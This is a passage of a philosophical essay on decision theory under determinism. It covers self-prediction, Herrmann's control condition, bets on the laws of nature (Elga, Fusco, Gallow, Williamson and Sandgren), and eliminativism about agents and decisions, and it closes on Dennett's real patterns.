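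A prediction about your own choices can also be a bad reason to act. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White, who is bad at keeping secrets. Knowing that he will probably betray a friend's secret eventually, Pierre tells it now to impress some popular people. In a second version, he tells it now because he would do more damage by blurting it out later. Both versions use the same prediction, but only the first Pierre seems to be making an excuse, so the problem is his reason for telling the secret, not that he predicted his own behaviour.

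These examples make a strong case that people can decide on things they already expect to do. Whether they also answer Levi depends on what "certain" means. If it means a credence of exactly 1, the alternative has a credence of zero, and EDT can't assign it a value. Hieronymi says that a person needn't seriously imagine the alternative, just as someone who concludes that twice two is four needn't imagine any other answer. That is plausible for a parent who comforts a frightened child without a second thought, but less helpful to an agent who has to calculate which option is best. Still, few people who say they are certain they will marry mean that their credence is exactly 1.

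### When probability tracks desirability

Herrmann also wants to do without a separate standpoint. His agent sees herself as part of nature and has credences about her own acts, just as she does about the weather. But she needs a way to tell which things are up to her. Herrmann proposes that an agent takes herself to control a matter when its probability tracks its desirability. If she learns something that makes an act better than the alternatives, the act becomes more probable.

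Here is his condition for complete control. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be a set of possibilities of which exactly one will come true. Let E be a piece of evidence, and let L(E) be the event that the agent learns it. For every possibility A in the set, there must be some evidence E that she might learn such that:

1. U(A | E) > U(B | E) for every other possibility B in the set.
2. P(A | L(E)) = 1.

The evidence E would make A the most desirable possibility, and if she learned E, A would be certain to happen. Any evidence she might learn that makes a possibility the most desirable must also make it certain. E can be trivial, which covers the case where she learns nothing new.

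Herrmann's example comes from John Keats's unfinished poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the young god Apollo, whose sister Artemis may come to help. Hyperion can ask Phoebe, who never makes a false prophecy but might ignore him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Artemis has a 40% chance of joining and that Phoebe has a 50% chance of answering, whatever Artemis does. Fighting Apollo alone has a utility of 10, fighting both −10, and not fighting 0. If Phoebe ignores him, fighting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, so he fights.

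| | Artemis stays away | Artemis joins |
|---|---|---|
| Phoebe answers | 30%: he fights (10) | 20%: he doesn't fight (0) |
| Phoebe ignores him | 30%: he fights (10) | 20%: he fights (−10) |

Before he asks, Hyperion's credence that he will fight is 80%. The condition holds for both acts:

- **Not fighting:** If Artemis joins, not fighting is better, by 0 to −10. If he learns that she is joining, he certainly won't fight.
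- **Fighting:** Given no new evidence, fighting has a desirability of (0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) / 0.8 = 5, against 0 for not fighting. If he learns nothing, he certainly fights.

The condition fails for whether Artemis joins. Hyperion would much prefer her to stay away, but if Phoebe ignores him, the chance that Artemis stays away is still only 60%.

Hyperion can therefore predict his choice while he is still making it. His prediction is uncertain because he doesn't yet know what he will learn, and it changes as he learns more. Herrmann also gives a weaker condition for people who can only *try* to do something, such as a marathon runner who suspects she may give up. Under this condition, learning the evidence only has to make the best possibility more probable than it would be if the evidence were merely true, without making any other possibility more probable. Hyperion is 50% likely not to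 fight if Artemis is joining, but certain not to if he learns this.

Once Hyperion has all his evidence, one act has a probability of 1, and Herrmann agrees with Levi that Hyperion then has nothing left to decide. Herrmann accepts that there is never a moment when an agent could really have done otherwise. He thinks deliberating is enough for a modest kind of agency, even if we are rational automata in Levi's sense.

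His condition seems too strict in some cases. A parent may be unable to think of anything she could learn that would make her abandon her child. Abandoning the child then fails the condition, so she would not count as controlling whether she stays. Yet, as Hieronymi would say, staying depends on her decision.

The condition can also be too weak. Gallow imagines two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both hold $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would take Lefty, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take Righty. As you lean towards Lefty, you become more confident that the boxes hold $100, but you can't affect what is in them. Gallow, who defends CDT, says that you control only your credence, and that taking Lefty for this reason confuses control over your credence with control over the contents.

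Suppose that you follow EDT and might learn that any $100 in the boxes is forged and would get you arrested. If you learned this, you would take Righty, and the boxes would certainly hold $10. If you learned nothing, you would take Lefty, and the boxes would certainly hold $100. The probability of each amount tracks its desirability, so by Herrmann's condition you would believe that you control what is in the boxes. Herrmann leaves open whether his condition is sufficient for control, and mentions that one could replace its ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones. The contents of the boxes would then not count as under your control, but an evidential decision theorist would have no reason to accept the change.

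## What happens when a bet depends on the laws of physics themselves?

In most decisions, an agent can ignore fundamental physics, much as Drescher's agent needed only a rough model of cliffs. But someone could offer her a bet on the laws of nature or the distant past. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised such bets to show that CDT gives bad advice to people who believe in determinism.

### Different laws or a different past

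Suppose that determinism is true and that a woman didn't blink a moment ago. If she had blinked, either a law of physics would have been broken or the universe would have been at least slightly different at every earlier time. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, takes this example from the philosopher Cian Dorr and finds both possibilities very strange.

The dilemma is awkward for CDT, which holds fixed whatever an agent can't causally affect. She can't affect the distant past or the laws of physics, but *Decision-making under determinism* points out that we can't hold both fixed and still vary her choice.

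On David Lewis's theory, the nearest worlds in which she blinks match ours until just before the blink, when a small violation of our laws, which philosophers call a *miracle*, causes it. Dorr instead keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, report his defence that the differences would be tiny and highly specific, such as the exact arrangement of some atoms. Hardly anyone tries to discover such details, whereas people spend their lives trying to discover the laws.

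Which of them is right makes no difference to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. She would have stayed dry whether a miracle or a few displaced atoms had led her to take it.

### A bet on the laws

Let D be a deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, and suppose that an agent is 90% confident that D is true. In the first of the two bets that Fusco discusses, she bets for D by raising her hand and against it by keeping her hand down. With a prize of $100, the payoffs are:

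| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (bet for D) | $100 | $0 |
| Keep hand down (bet against D) | $0 | $100 |

She should surely bet for D. If D would be true or false whatever she did, betting for it is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90 and betting against it is worth $10.

On Lewis's reading, however, D might have been false if she had chosen differently. If D is true and she raises her hand, she wins. But if she had kept it down, there would have been a miracle, D would have been false, and she would have won that bet too. If D is true and she keeps her hand down, she loses, but by the same reasoning she would also have lost if she had raised it.

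| What is actually the case | What betting for D would pay | What betting against D would pay |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and she bets for it | $100 | $100 |
| D is true and she bets against it | $0 | $0 |
| D is false | $0 | $100 |

(The last row excludes worlds where the only violation of D is the one that produced her choice. In those worlds, the two bets pay the same.) Betting against D is never worse than betting on it and is better if D is false, so CDT favors betting against D by $10, even though she is 90% confident that D is true.

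Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* describes a version in which the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing breaks them. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and $0 if there is. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. She is therefore sure to get $10 if she takes *a* and $1 if she takes *b*. On Lewis's reading, though, if she takes *a*, she would have got $11 from *b*, and if she takes *b*, she would have got $0 from *a*. CDT therefore recommends *b*, and she gets $1.

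Dorr's reading handles both bets correctly, because it keeps the laws the same whatever she does. But it fails if the bet is about the past. Suppose she is certain that the universe began in a particular microstate. Bet *a* now pays $10 if it did and $0 if it didn't, while *b* pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. If she had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in a different microstate, so CDT again recommends *b*.

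Nobody could have good evidence for such a precise description of the early universe. Gallow notes that some philosophers don't trust their judgements about cases this outlandish. Williamson and Sandgren reply that causal decision theorists rely on Newcomb's problem, which is also far-fetched.

### Newcomb's problem with the past in the box

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, adds another bet, which Fusco also discusses. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises her hand now. She very much wants H to be true, and she also slightly prefers to keep her hand down. In dollars, her preferences might be:

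| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep hand down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The state of the world in 1900 corresponds to the contents of the opaque box, and D corresponds to the predictor's method. Causal decision theorists therefore think the agent should keep her hand down, while evidential decision theorists think she should raise it.

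Neither reading of the counterfactual gives causal decision theorists what they want in both bets:

| | Bet on D | Bet on H |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict they want | Raise hand | Keep hand down |
| Lewis: the laws would have been different | Keep hand down | Keep hand down |
| Dorr: the past would have been different | Raise hand | Raise hand |

Elga proves that a better theory of counterfactuals won't help. The proof covers every theory that ranks an option by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences *on the supposition* that she takes that option. EDT and the standard versions of CDT work this way, but they differ about what supposing involves. Let P↑ be her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ her credences on the supposition that she keeps it down.

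1. Raising is better in the bet on D only if P↑(D) is greater than P↓(not D).
2. Keeping her hand down is better in the bet on H, however small the bonus for doing so, only if P↑(H) is no greater than P↓(H).
3. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. So P↑(D) is no greater than P↑(H).
4. If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false. So P↓(H) is no greater than P↓(not D).
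5. By steps 2, 3 and 4, P↑(D) is no greater than P↓(not D), which contradicts step 1.

A causal decision theorist therefore has to give up either one of the verdicts or the idea that a single method of supposing works for both bets. Elga, who is a causal decision theorist, wishes he didn't have to choose.

### Fusco: the prizes change her credences

The proof assumes that the agent has the same credences when she evaluates both bets. Fusco argues that learning about the prizes can change an agent's credence about what she will do, as it does for the traveller in Death in Damascus.

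In one of Fusco's examples, a woman who lives in Hoboken can stay there tonight or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor she regards as infallible has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that she would go. If she starts out 75% confident that she will stay, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. She leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken. Suppose instead that a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw that she would stay. She can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends going, and as she sets off she becomes more confident that she won't find the $20. She starts both problems with the same credences, but they differ by the time she acts.

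In the same way, the agent in Elga's cases might become confident that H is true as she decides to bet on D, and confident that H is false as she decides to keep her hand down in the other bet. If someone offers her both bets at once, their payoffs add up. If the prize for being right about D is over $1,000, keeping her hand down then no longer pays more in every case, so Fusco thinks a two-boxer may raise her hand.

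This removes an assumption that the proof needs, but doesn't seem enough to secure both verdicts. On Lewis's reading, betting against D is at least as good as betting for it whatever the agent expects to do, so changing that expectation can't make betting for D better. On Dorr's reading, raising her hand remains better in the bet on H as long as she is confident of D. Fusco deliberately assumes very little about how supposition works and takes no side on whether the laws or the past would have been different. A full defence would need more detail on these points.

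### Law-abiding causal decision theory

Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep D fixed in the first bet. One is to allow *impossible worlds*, an idea they take from Daniel Nolan. In the nearest world where the agent acts differently, the past and the laws are the same as ours, even though together they rule out what she does. To stop everything from following from this contradiction, they treat worlds with more impossibilities as further from ours. A world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close, while a world in which every statement is true is very far away.

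Their other suggestion is to read the bet as about the *actual* world. If the agent had acted differently, a law would have been broken in that other situation, but this wouldn't change whether D is true in the world where she places the bet. On either suggestion, betting for D is worth $90 and betting against it is worth $10.

Keeping the laws fixed causes trouble when the agent learns what they determine. Suppose a physicist tells her that D, if true, determines that she won't bet on it. She remains 90% confident of D, so CDT still recommends betting on it, even though she now knows she can't win that bet. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) discusses a similar case of Ahmed's. Let P describe a past state of the world and its laws. The agent knows that if P is true, she is determined to take Bet 2, and if P is false, she is determined to take Bet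 1.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $1 |
| Bet 2 | $2 | −$10 |

Bet 1 pays more in both columns, so CDT recommends it. But anyone who takes Bet 1 gets $1, and anyone who takes Bet 2 gets $2. Under Sandgren and Williamson's *selective* causal decision theory, the agent should ignore any outcome that she knows would require a breach of the actual laws. She therefore ignores the $10 and the −$10, compares $1 with $2, and takes Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know of any outcome that would break a law, so the theory still recommends taking both boxes. Kment's related proposal in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* is that the agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect.

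The selective theory also changes the advice about H. The agent knows that if D and H are both true, keeping her hand down would break a law, and that if D is true and H is false, raising it would. Once she ignores those outcomes, raising her hand is better. Elga therefore lists the theory among those that abandon the two-boxer's reasoning in special cases.

It is also unclear how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break a law before she ignores it. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high credence or knowledge, but don't choose between them. If they require certainty, an agent who is only 99% sure what P determines should go back to Bet 1, even though she will probably get $1 instead of $2.

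### Gallow: hold each fixed, but not both together

Gallow wants to say both that the laws would still have held if the agent had chosen differently and that the past would have been the same. The method is *interventionist*, meaning that, like FDT's, it changes one variable and recalculates only what depends on it.

In the bet about miracles, let A be 1 if the agent takes bet *a* and 0 if she takes *b*. Let M be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if there isn't. Her winnings in dollars are:

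W = 10A(1 − M) + 11(1 − A)M + (1 − A)(1 − M)

In the actual case, A is 1 and M is 0, so W is 10. We find what *b* would have paid by setting A to 0 and leaving M at 0, which makes W 1. CDT now recommends *a*. CDT also gives the right advice in the bet on the past if we use a similar model with a variable for the initial state of the universe.

The model is correct only if A doesn't influence M. That looks doubtful on Lewis's theory, since the nearest worlds where she takes *b* contain a miracle. Gallow answers that she could also have taken *a* in slightly different ways, and that on Lewis's theory most of those would have needed a miracle too. So neither value of A guarantees that there is no miracle.

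We can't put the laws, the initial state and her choice into one model as variables, because the first two together fix the third, and Gallow allows only models in which every combination of values is possible. So if she had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and the past would have been the same, but it doesn't follow that *both* would have been true together. Ordinary reasoning about counterfactuals does allow that inference.

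Schwarz objects to this in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. With slightly simplified numbers, suppose one ticket pays $1 if the laws are never broken and another pays $1 if the universe began in the state the agent thinks it did. Each costs 50 cents, and Gallow's theory recommends buying either. A third ticket costs $1 and pays $2 if both conditions hold, $1 if only one does and nothing if neither does. It has the same cost and payoffs as the other two tickets together, but Gallow's theory can't evaluate it because no permitted model contains both conditions.

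Gallow replied that someone might sensibly bet that a coin won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will do neither. That is true, but the third ticket pays $1 for each condition that holds, so it isn't a bet that both hold. A coin ticket with the same structure would pay $1 however the coin landed, and is easy to value.

Another of Schwarz's cases uses a weaker description of the laws. Suppose that the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. A model can include both the initial state and the claim that some law of this form holds, because together they leave the agent's choice open. Suppose also that she can bet that a certain historical event never happened, that she would do so only if the number were 0, and that the event wouldn't have happened if the number were 0. The theory then seems to imply that if she had made the bet, the event would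 never have happened. Gallow accepted that a simplification in the paper had caused this problem, and answered that an earlier version of the theory avoids it by requiring a model's equations to also hold in some counterfactual situations. Schwarz finds this requirement strange, because a world with a miracle might well have a different causal structure from ours.

### Is there still a decision to make?

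Some causal decision theorists avoid the bad advice by denying that the agent faces a decision. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that a consistent agent facing a perfectly reliable predictor can't think that both of her acts are open. This is close to Panickssery's view. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the same reasoning would rule out every decision in a deterministic world, since the laws and the past would always amount to a perfect predictor.

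James Joyce makes the more limited claim that there is no real decision when the states that determine the payoffs also determine what the agent does. Someone with an umbrella still has a decision to make, because the rain doesn't determine whether she takes it. Fusco is sympathetic to this view, but thinks an agent does face a decision if she can choose either option and thereby become justifiably confident that she will take it.

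Sandgren and Williamson object that good advice can depend on what the laws determine. They describe three acts and three possible states. Each state rules out a different act and leaves the other two possible. The first act would pay $100 in the state that rules it out, and it pays nothing in the other two. The other acts each pay $10 in both states that allow them. The agent should obviously avoid the first act, even if she doesn't know which two acts are possible.

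*Causal Decision Theory is false* assumes *soft determinism*, on which agents in a deterministic world can still make free choices. In its example, a woman called Suzie is free to take either of two bets, even though earlier causes determine which one she takes. Ahmed thinks that she should take one of them and that CDT recommends the other. This argument about which decision theory is correct would make no sense if Suzie had no decision to make. She can use EDT to choose a bet without settling whether the laws or the past would have been different if she had chosen otherwise, although a two-boxer will still reject EDT's advice about H.

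The underlying dilemma would remain even without agents. Gallow points out that many scientific explanations rely on counterfactuals. An engineer might say that a bridge would have stood if its bolts had been thicker. If determinism is true, thicker bolts would also have required different laws or a different past.

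## Can talk of agents, identities and decisions be given up?

Unless we describe a woman as choosing, we can't ask whether the laws or the past would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. An eliminativist avoids the question by dropping that description. Panickssery said that there are no agents, identities or decisions at the level of atoms, and concluded that decision theory applies at another level. An eliminativist agrees about the atoms but concludes that there are no real decisions at any level for the theory to describe.

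### Comparing worlds instead of acts

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, posted on LessWrong in 2018 by a writer known as shminux, tries to do without choices. Shminux thinks people are automata who believe they are free agents, and that what feels like making a decision is learning which of several possible worlds is the actual one. On this view, a person is like a passenger in a car who watches the landscape change and believes she is steering.

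To analyse a problem on this view, we list the possible worlds, strike out those that the problem rules out, and compare what an observer has in the others. (Shminux prefers "observer" to "agent" because it doesn't imply having a choice.) Newcomb's problem has four combinations of act and box contents:

| Boxes taken | Opaque box | Winnings | Possible with a perfect predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
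| Both | Full | $1,001,000 | No |
| Opaque only | Full | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Both | Empty | $1,000 | Yes |
| Opaque only | Empty | $0 | No |

A perfect predictor rules out the best world, where someone takes both boxes and the opaque box is full, and also the world where someone takes only the opaque box and it is empty. In the two worlds that remain, the one-boxer is $999,000 richer than the two-boxer. CDT recommends two-boxing because it compares the first row with the second and the third with the fourth, but each comparison uses a world that shminux has struck out.

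If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, all four worlds are possible and we have to weight them by their probabilities. The averages are then the same as EDT's, so shminux's method looks much like EDT without an agent.

### Which worlds count?

Shminux hopes to avoid disputes about causes and counterfactuals, but similar disputes arise over which worlds to compare. In one of the post's examples, taken from Yudkowsky and Soares, a woman hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

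| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

On average, a woman who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and a woman who would refuse loses $10,000. Shminux therefore ranks refusing above paying.

But suppose the letter has arrived. The woman now knows she isn't in either of the worlds without a letter. If she rules those out too, she is left with one world where she pays and loses $1,000, and another where she refuses and loses $1,000,000, so paying looks far better. Shminux gets the opposite answer by still counting worlds that the woman knows aren't hers. That may be right, but it depends on whether to judge a policy before or after the evidence comes in, which is also what people disagree about in the bomb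 case.

Another example is a driver who will pass two exits that look the same, and who can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Shminux lists three possible worlds, and the best of them is worth 4. But a driver who always does the same thing at an exit can't get there, because he will either leave at the first exit or pass both. He has to choose at random. If he drives on with probability *c* at each exit, his average payoff is

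4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is highest when *c* is 2/3 and the payoff is 4/3. The list of three worlds doesn't contain this answer. To find it, we have to compare policies that the driver might follow, which brings back something very like options.

### Who receives the advice?

"One-boxers end up richer" describes two groups of people, much as "tall people earn more" does. It becomes advice only if hearing it might lead someone to take one box. Shminux writes that twins in a prisoner's dilemma would probably be smart enough to cooperate, "at least after reading this post". When a commenter asked whether this was a recommendation, shminux replied that it may feel like one, but that there is no physical basis for treating anyone as picking one of the possible worlds. The commenter then asked whether shminux really had no hope that a reader would cooperate because of the post.

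If the post persuades a reader to cooperate, her conclusion has affected what she does. Chrysippus made the same point about a patient who decides to call a doctor. Shminux claims that the view helps people make better decisions, and admits that this claim is ironic. It could be true only if readers can weigh what they read and act on it.

A more cautious eliminativist could, without contradiction, give up advice and keep the statistics. Researchers might find that people who follow a certain rule of thumb tend to succeed in business, and report this without telling anyone to follow the rule. But a reader who wonders whether to adopt the rule still has to work out whether it helps people succeed or whether successful people merely happen to use it.

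*Coherent Care* separates decision theory as advice to an agent from decision theory as a guide to design, which compares how different procedures do when someone puts them into the same problem. Engineers could compare procedures as they compare engines, without saying that any of the procedures makes a choice, but the engineers themselves would still have to choose which procedure to build.

### Decision theory as an effective theory

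In the comments, shminux makes a concession that changes the view a good deal. A commenter proposed that a low-level and a high-level description of the same system can both be true. Let *t* be the physical law that takes each microstate to the next one, and let *f* assign a high-level state to each microstate. Let *T* be the high-level law, which gives a set of possible next states and may leave more than one open. The descriptions are compatible if, for every microstate *m*,

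f(t(m)) ∈ T(f(m)).

This means that the high-level state physics actually leads to is always one that the high-level law allows. List's model of Ruth in her kitchen meets this condition.

Shminux accepted the proposal, as long as "true" was replaced with "useful", and compared it to thermodynamics. We can say that compressing a gas heats it without tracking the gas's molecules. Similarly, decision theory could be an *effective theory*, one that works at its own level without describing neurons or ion channels. Shminux allowed that, in this sense, a person's decision can cause a change in the world. This seemed to shminux to be a kind of compatibilism, and shminux objected only to the idea that a single microstate could lead to several high-level states, which List doesn't claim.

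After this concession, it is hard to see what the elimination removes. Few people think the molecular theory of heat showed that nothing is hot. Shminux would answer that "hot" is also only a useful word, as are "car" and "electron", but then agents have the same status as cars and electrons. Another commenter asked how shminux knew that people who say agents exist mean anything more than that we can usefully model some systems as agents.

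### Could a physical description replace agents?

Ismael (2014), in *preamble and preface to Written in Stone*, denies that physics shows we are not free. Agents don't appear in the fundamental theories of physics, but neither do banks. To conclude that there are no agents, an eliminativist needs the further premise that nothing exists unless it appears in those theories. One of shminux's critics objected that this sort of argument would also rule out jumbo jets, cars and atoms, since they are all made of parts.

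Shminux's reason for treating agents differently from cars is that things seem less like agents the better we understand them. This is true of some things. A child may think a wind-up toy is trying to escape until she sees the spring. But a commenter who understood how certain chess programs work still treated them as pursuing a goal, because he couldn't calculate their moves himself.

Another commenter argued that agency consists of control systems, which we can detect by experiment. If we open a window on a cold day, a thermostat turns up the heating and the room stays warm, no matter how much we know about its wiring. A thermostat doesn't compare acts, so it isn't an agent in the sense that matters to decision theory. But we can also test whether a system compares acts. Drescher's simulated agent changes direction when the payoffs change, no matter how well an observer knows its program.

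A complete physical description could replace talk of agents in any single case, if we only wanted to predict what happened next. Newcomb's problem would be much harder to state this way. The predictor fills the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing, but someone can one-box in many physically different ways, such as with either hand, quickly or slowly, or by asking a friend to fetch the box. To list the microstates that count as one-boxing, a physicist would first have to know which of them were cases of a person taking one box, so an eliminativist would need the concept of an agent to write the list, even if the word "agent" didn't appear in it.

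### Could we give up identity?

Identity is easier to give up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued for *reductionism* about persons, the view that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences. He thought that people exist, as nations do, but that we could describe everything that happens in a life without saying that it happens to a person.

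Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of someone's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with her memories and character. They can't both be her, because there are two of them. Parfit thought we could know everything about the case without knowing whether either of them was her, because there would be nothing further to know. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which she has with both of them, and not identity.

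Now suppose a predictor studies her on Monday, the surgeons divide her on Tuesday, and on Wednesday each of the two people faces a separate pair of boxes. The predictor can base both forecasts on Monday's study. We can work out what CDT or EDT recommends to each person without knowing whether either is the woman the predictor studied. Soares similarly denied that any further fact makes one of several identical instances "you".

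Decision theory still needs something in place of identity, because applying it requires counting somebody's gains. A woman of 20, for example, might have to choose between spending $1,000 now and investing it to have $3,000 when she is 60. If she cares as much about her older self as about her present one, she should invest. Parfit thought people might reasonably care less about their distant future, because their psychological connections to it are weaker. If she gives her older self's gains a quarter of the weight, the $3,000 is worth only $750 to her, and she should spend the $1,000. Decision theory can handle either case, but it doesn't determine which weight she should use.

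*Coherent Care* suggests a different substitute, that an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose. Good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other, just as an animal's parts generally work together, as when a shark's skin helps it glide through the water. This view explains why a woman's plans on Monday should take account of what she will want on Friday. It may also group too much together, since a couple saving for the same house share a purpose without being one person. But decision theorists already treat organisations as agents, so some may not object.

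### Could we give up decisions?

How much an eliminativist has to remove depends on what a decision is taken to be. *Mystery Agency* argues that four puzzles about agency lead to a picture of agents with an infallible capacity to "will" various things, unconstrained by their circumstances and the natural order. It calls this picture crazy when stated explicitly, but almost correct. Nobody literally has such a power, and an eliminativist can reasonably reject it. But a decision theorist can still treat each option as something the agent will do if she picks it, while knowing that her hand might in fact slip.

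The process of comparing options and settling on one is harder to do without. Someone who wonders whether it will rain this evening can wait and see. If she wonders whether she will go to the beach, waiting usually won't help, because she will go only if she decides to. Shminux says she learns which world she is in, and in a sense she does, but she learns it by thinking about whether she would enjoy the beach and then making up her mind. Calling this "learning" describes the change in what she knows but leaves out how she settled the matter.

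Shminux could correctly reply that if she sits and waits all evening, she learns that she lives in the world where she stays at home. But perhaps she would have gone to the beach if she hadn't been trying to do without decisions.

### Does indispensability prove anything?

Suppose that we can't give up decisions. It might not follow that they are real. People could be unable to stop believing something false.

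The philosopher David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), argues that we are sometimes justified in believing in what we can't do without. Physicists believe in electrons partly because their best explanations need them. Enoch thinks that deliberation can justify beliefs in a similar way. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Deliberation is a project that we can't rationally opt out of.
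2. When we deliberate, we try to find out what we have most reason to do. This makes sense only if there are facts about what we have reason to do.
3. If a project that we can't opt out of needs something, we are justified in believing in it, at least unless we have good grounds for doubt.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such facts.

The second step seems plausible because someone choosing a career is trying to get the answer right, whereas a shopper in front of identical tins of soup can just pick one.

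Enoch's conclusion is about reasons, but the third step would also support belief in agents and decisions if deliberation needs them. It seems to, since it is hard to see how a woman could deliberate about her career without supposing that somebody is deliberating and that the result will depend on the deliberation.

The obvious objection is that needing a belief isn't evidence that it's true. A shipwrecked sailor may have to believe that a ship is coming in order to keep rowing, but his need doesn't make a ship more likely to come. The comparison with electrons doesn't answer this objection, because physicists' experiments would presumably have come out differently if there were no electrons, whereas people might deliberate in just the same way if there were no facts about reasons.

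Goff, in *Panpsychism and Free Will*, considers a sceptic who concludes that we are deluded in thinking we can deliberate. He replies that such a sceptic may be applying a double standard. Scientists also assume things they can't establish by experiment, for example that an external world exists and that careful use of the senses can tell them about it. A sceptic who accepts those assumptions should explain what is wrong with assuming that rational deliberation is possible.

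This is a fair reply, but it supports only what deliberation really needs, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Goff also describes E. J. Lowe's argument that responding to reasons requires *libertarian* freedom, in which a person causes her act and nothing causes her to do so. Lowe argued that if earlier causes produced all our decisions, reasons would not help explain what we do. With Enoch's third step, we could then reject determinism just because we deliberate, which seems a strange way to settle a question about physics. Lowe's premise is also doubtful. A person who brings an umbrella because the sky is dark is responding to a reason, even if earlier causes led her to look up and to care about staying dry.

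So an argument like Enoch's may justify belief in agents who weigh reasons and act on them, but it doesn't justify believing that they could have acted otherwise in exactly the same physical state, unless deliberation requires that too.

### Does physics presuppose agents?

Jessica Taylor argues that physics itself depends on agents, in a view that Taylor calls *critical agentialism*. Scientists should be able to test a hypothesis and find out if it is false. To test whether a match would light if someone struck it, an agent has to be able to strike it. To test the law of constant gravity, an agent chooses a height *h*, drops an object from it, and reads a printout from a camera. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the object's height after *t* seconds should be

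h − ½gt².

The law covers every height the agent might have chosen, not just the one it chose. Taylor therefore starts with an agent that observes and acts, and defines causes and physical laws in terms of what such an agent could find out. An eliminativist who denies that anybody observes or tests anything would undermine the evidence for physics.

Taylor's agent can still believe that it runs on a physical computer, in the sense that its observations and acts always match the computer's. It could discover that the belief was false by finding a mismatch. It can't use the belief to work out its next act and then do something else, because by the time it has worked out what the computer does, it has already acted.

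*Subjective implication decision theory*, Taylor's follow-up, applies the view to Newcomb's problem. The agent believes that the predictor filled the opaque box if and only if the agent will take that box alone. Taking one box therefore pays more, so the agent takes one. The agent considers what follows from its own act rather than what would happen if something interfered with the computer, so the usual argument for two-boxing doesn't come up. An agent following this theory also pays the $1,000 in the termite case, where shminux recommends refusing.

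One commenter objected, much as Panickssery would, that there is no agency in a world with perfect predictors. Taylor answered that the computer never blocks the agent's choice, since it never makes the agent do something other than what the agent tries to do. Another critic replied that the third-person description overrides the first-person one, just as someone who feels like a million dollars but doesn't have a million in the bank isn't a millionaire.

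Taylor rejects the idea of a description from no point of view and says that every third-person perspective is someone's first-person perspective from another time and place. According to relativity, two observers can measure different speeds for the same object without either being wrong. Taylor suggests that an act may likewise be open from the agent's perspective and settled from the predictor's. The critic replies that relativity doesn't make everything relative, since all observers agree about the speed of light, and that determinism is a claim about the universe as a whole.

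The critic seems right about this, because whether the laws and the past entail an event doesn't depend on when we ask, unlike whether it has happened *yet*. The argument about testing also proves less than Taylor wants. Palaeontologists learn about dinosaurs by digging up bones, but dinosaurs existed long before anybody dug. A test also doesn't need someone who could have done otherwise. A machine that dropped objects from a fixed list of heights could refute the law of gravity, as long as nobody had chosen the list to hide the law's failures.

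Taylor's argument creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep physics and drop everything else. An eliminativist who cites experiments as evidence has to say that some physical events are tests and that some marks on paper are records of them. Like "decision", "test" and "record" aren't terms of particle physics.

### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. Consider a row of 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1, except that ten of them are wrong. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out one place among 1,000, so we could instead give the locations of the ten errors in about 100 bits, plus a few to state the rule. If half the digits were wrong at random, this method would save nothing. The pattern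 in the first row exists whether or not anyone notices it.

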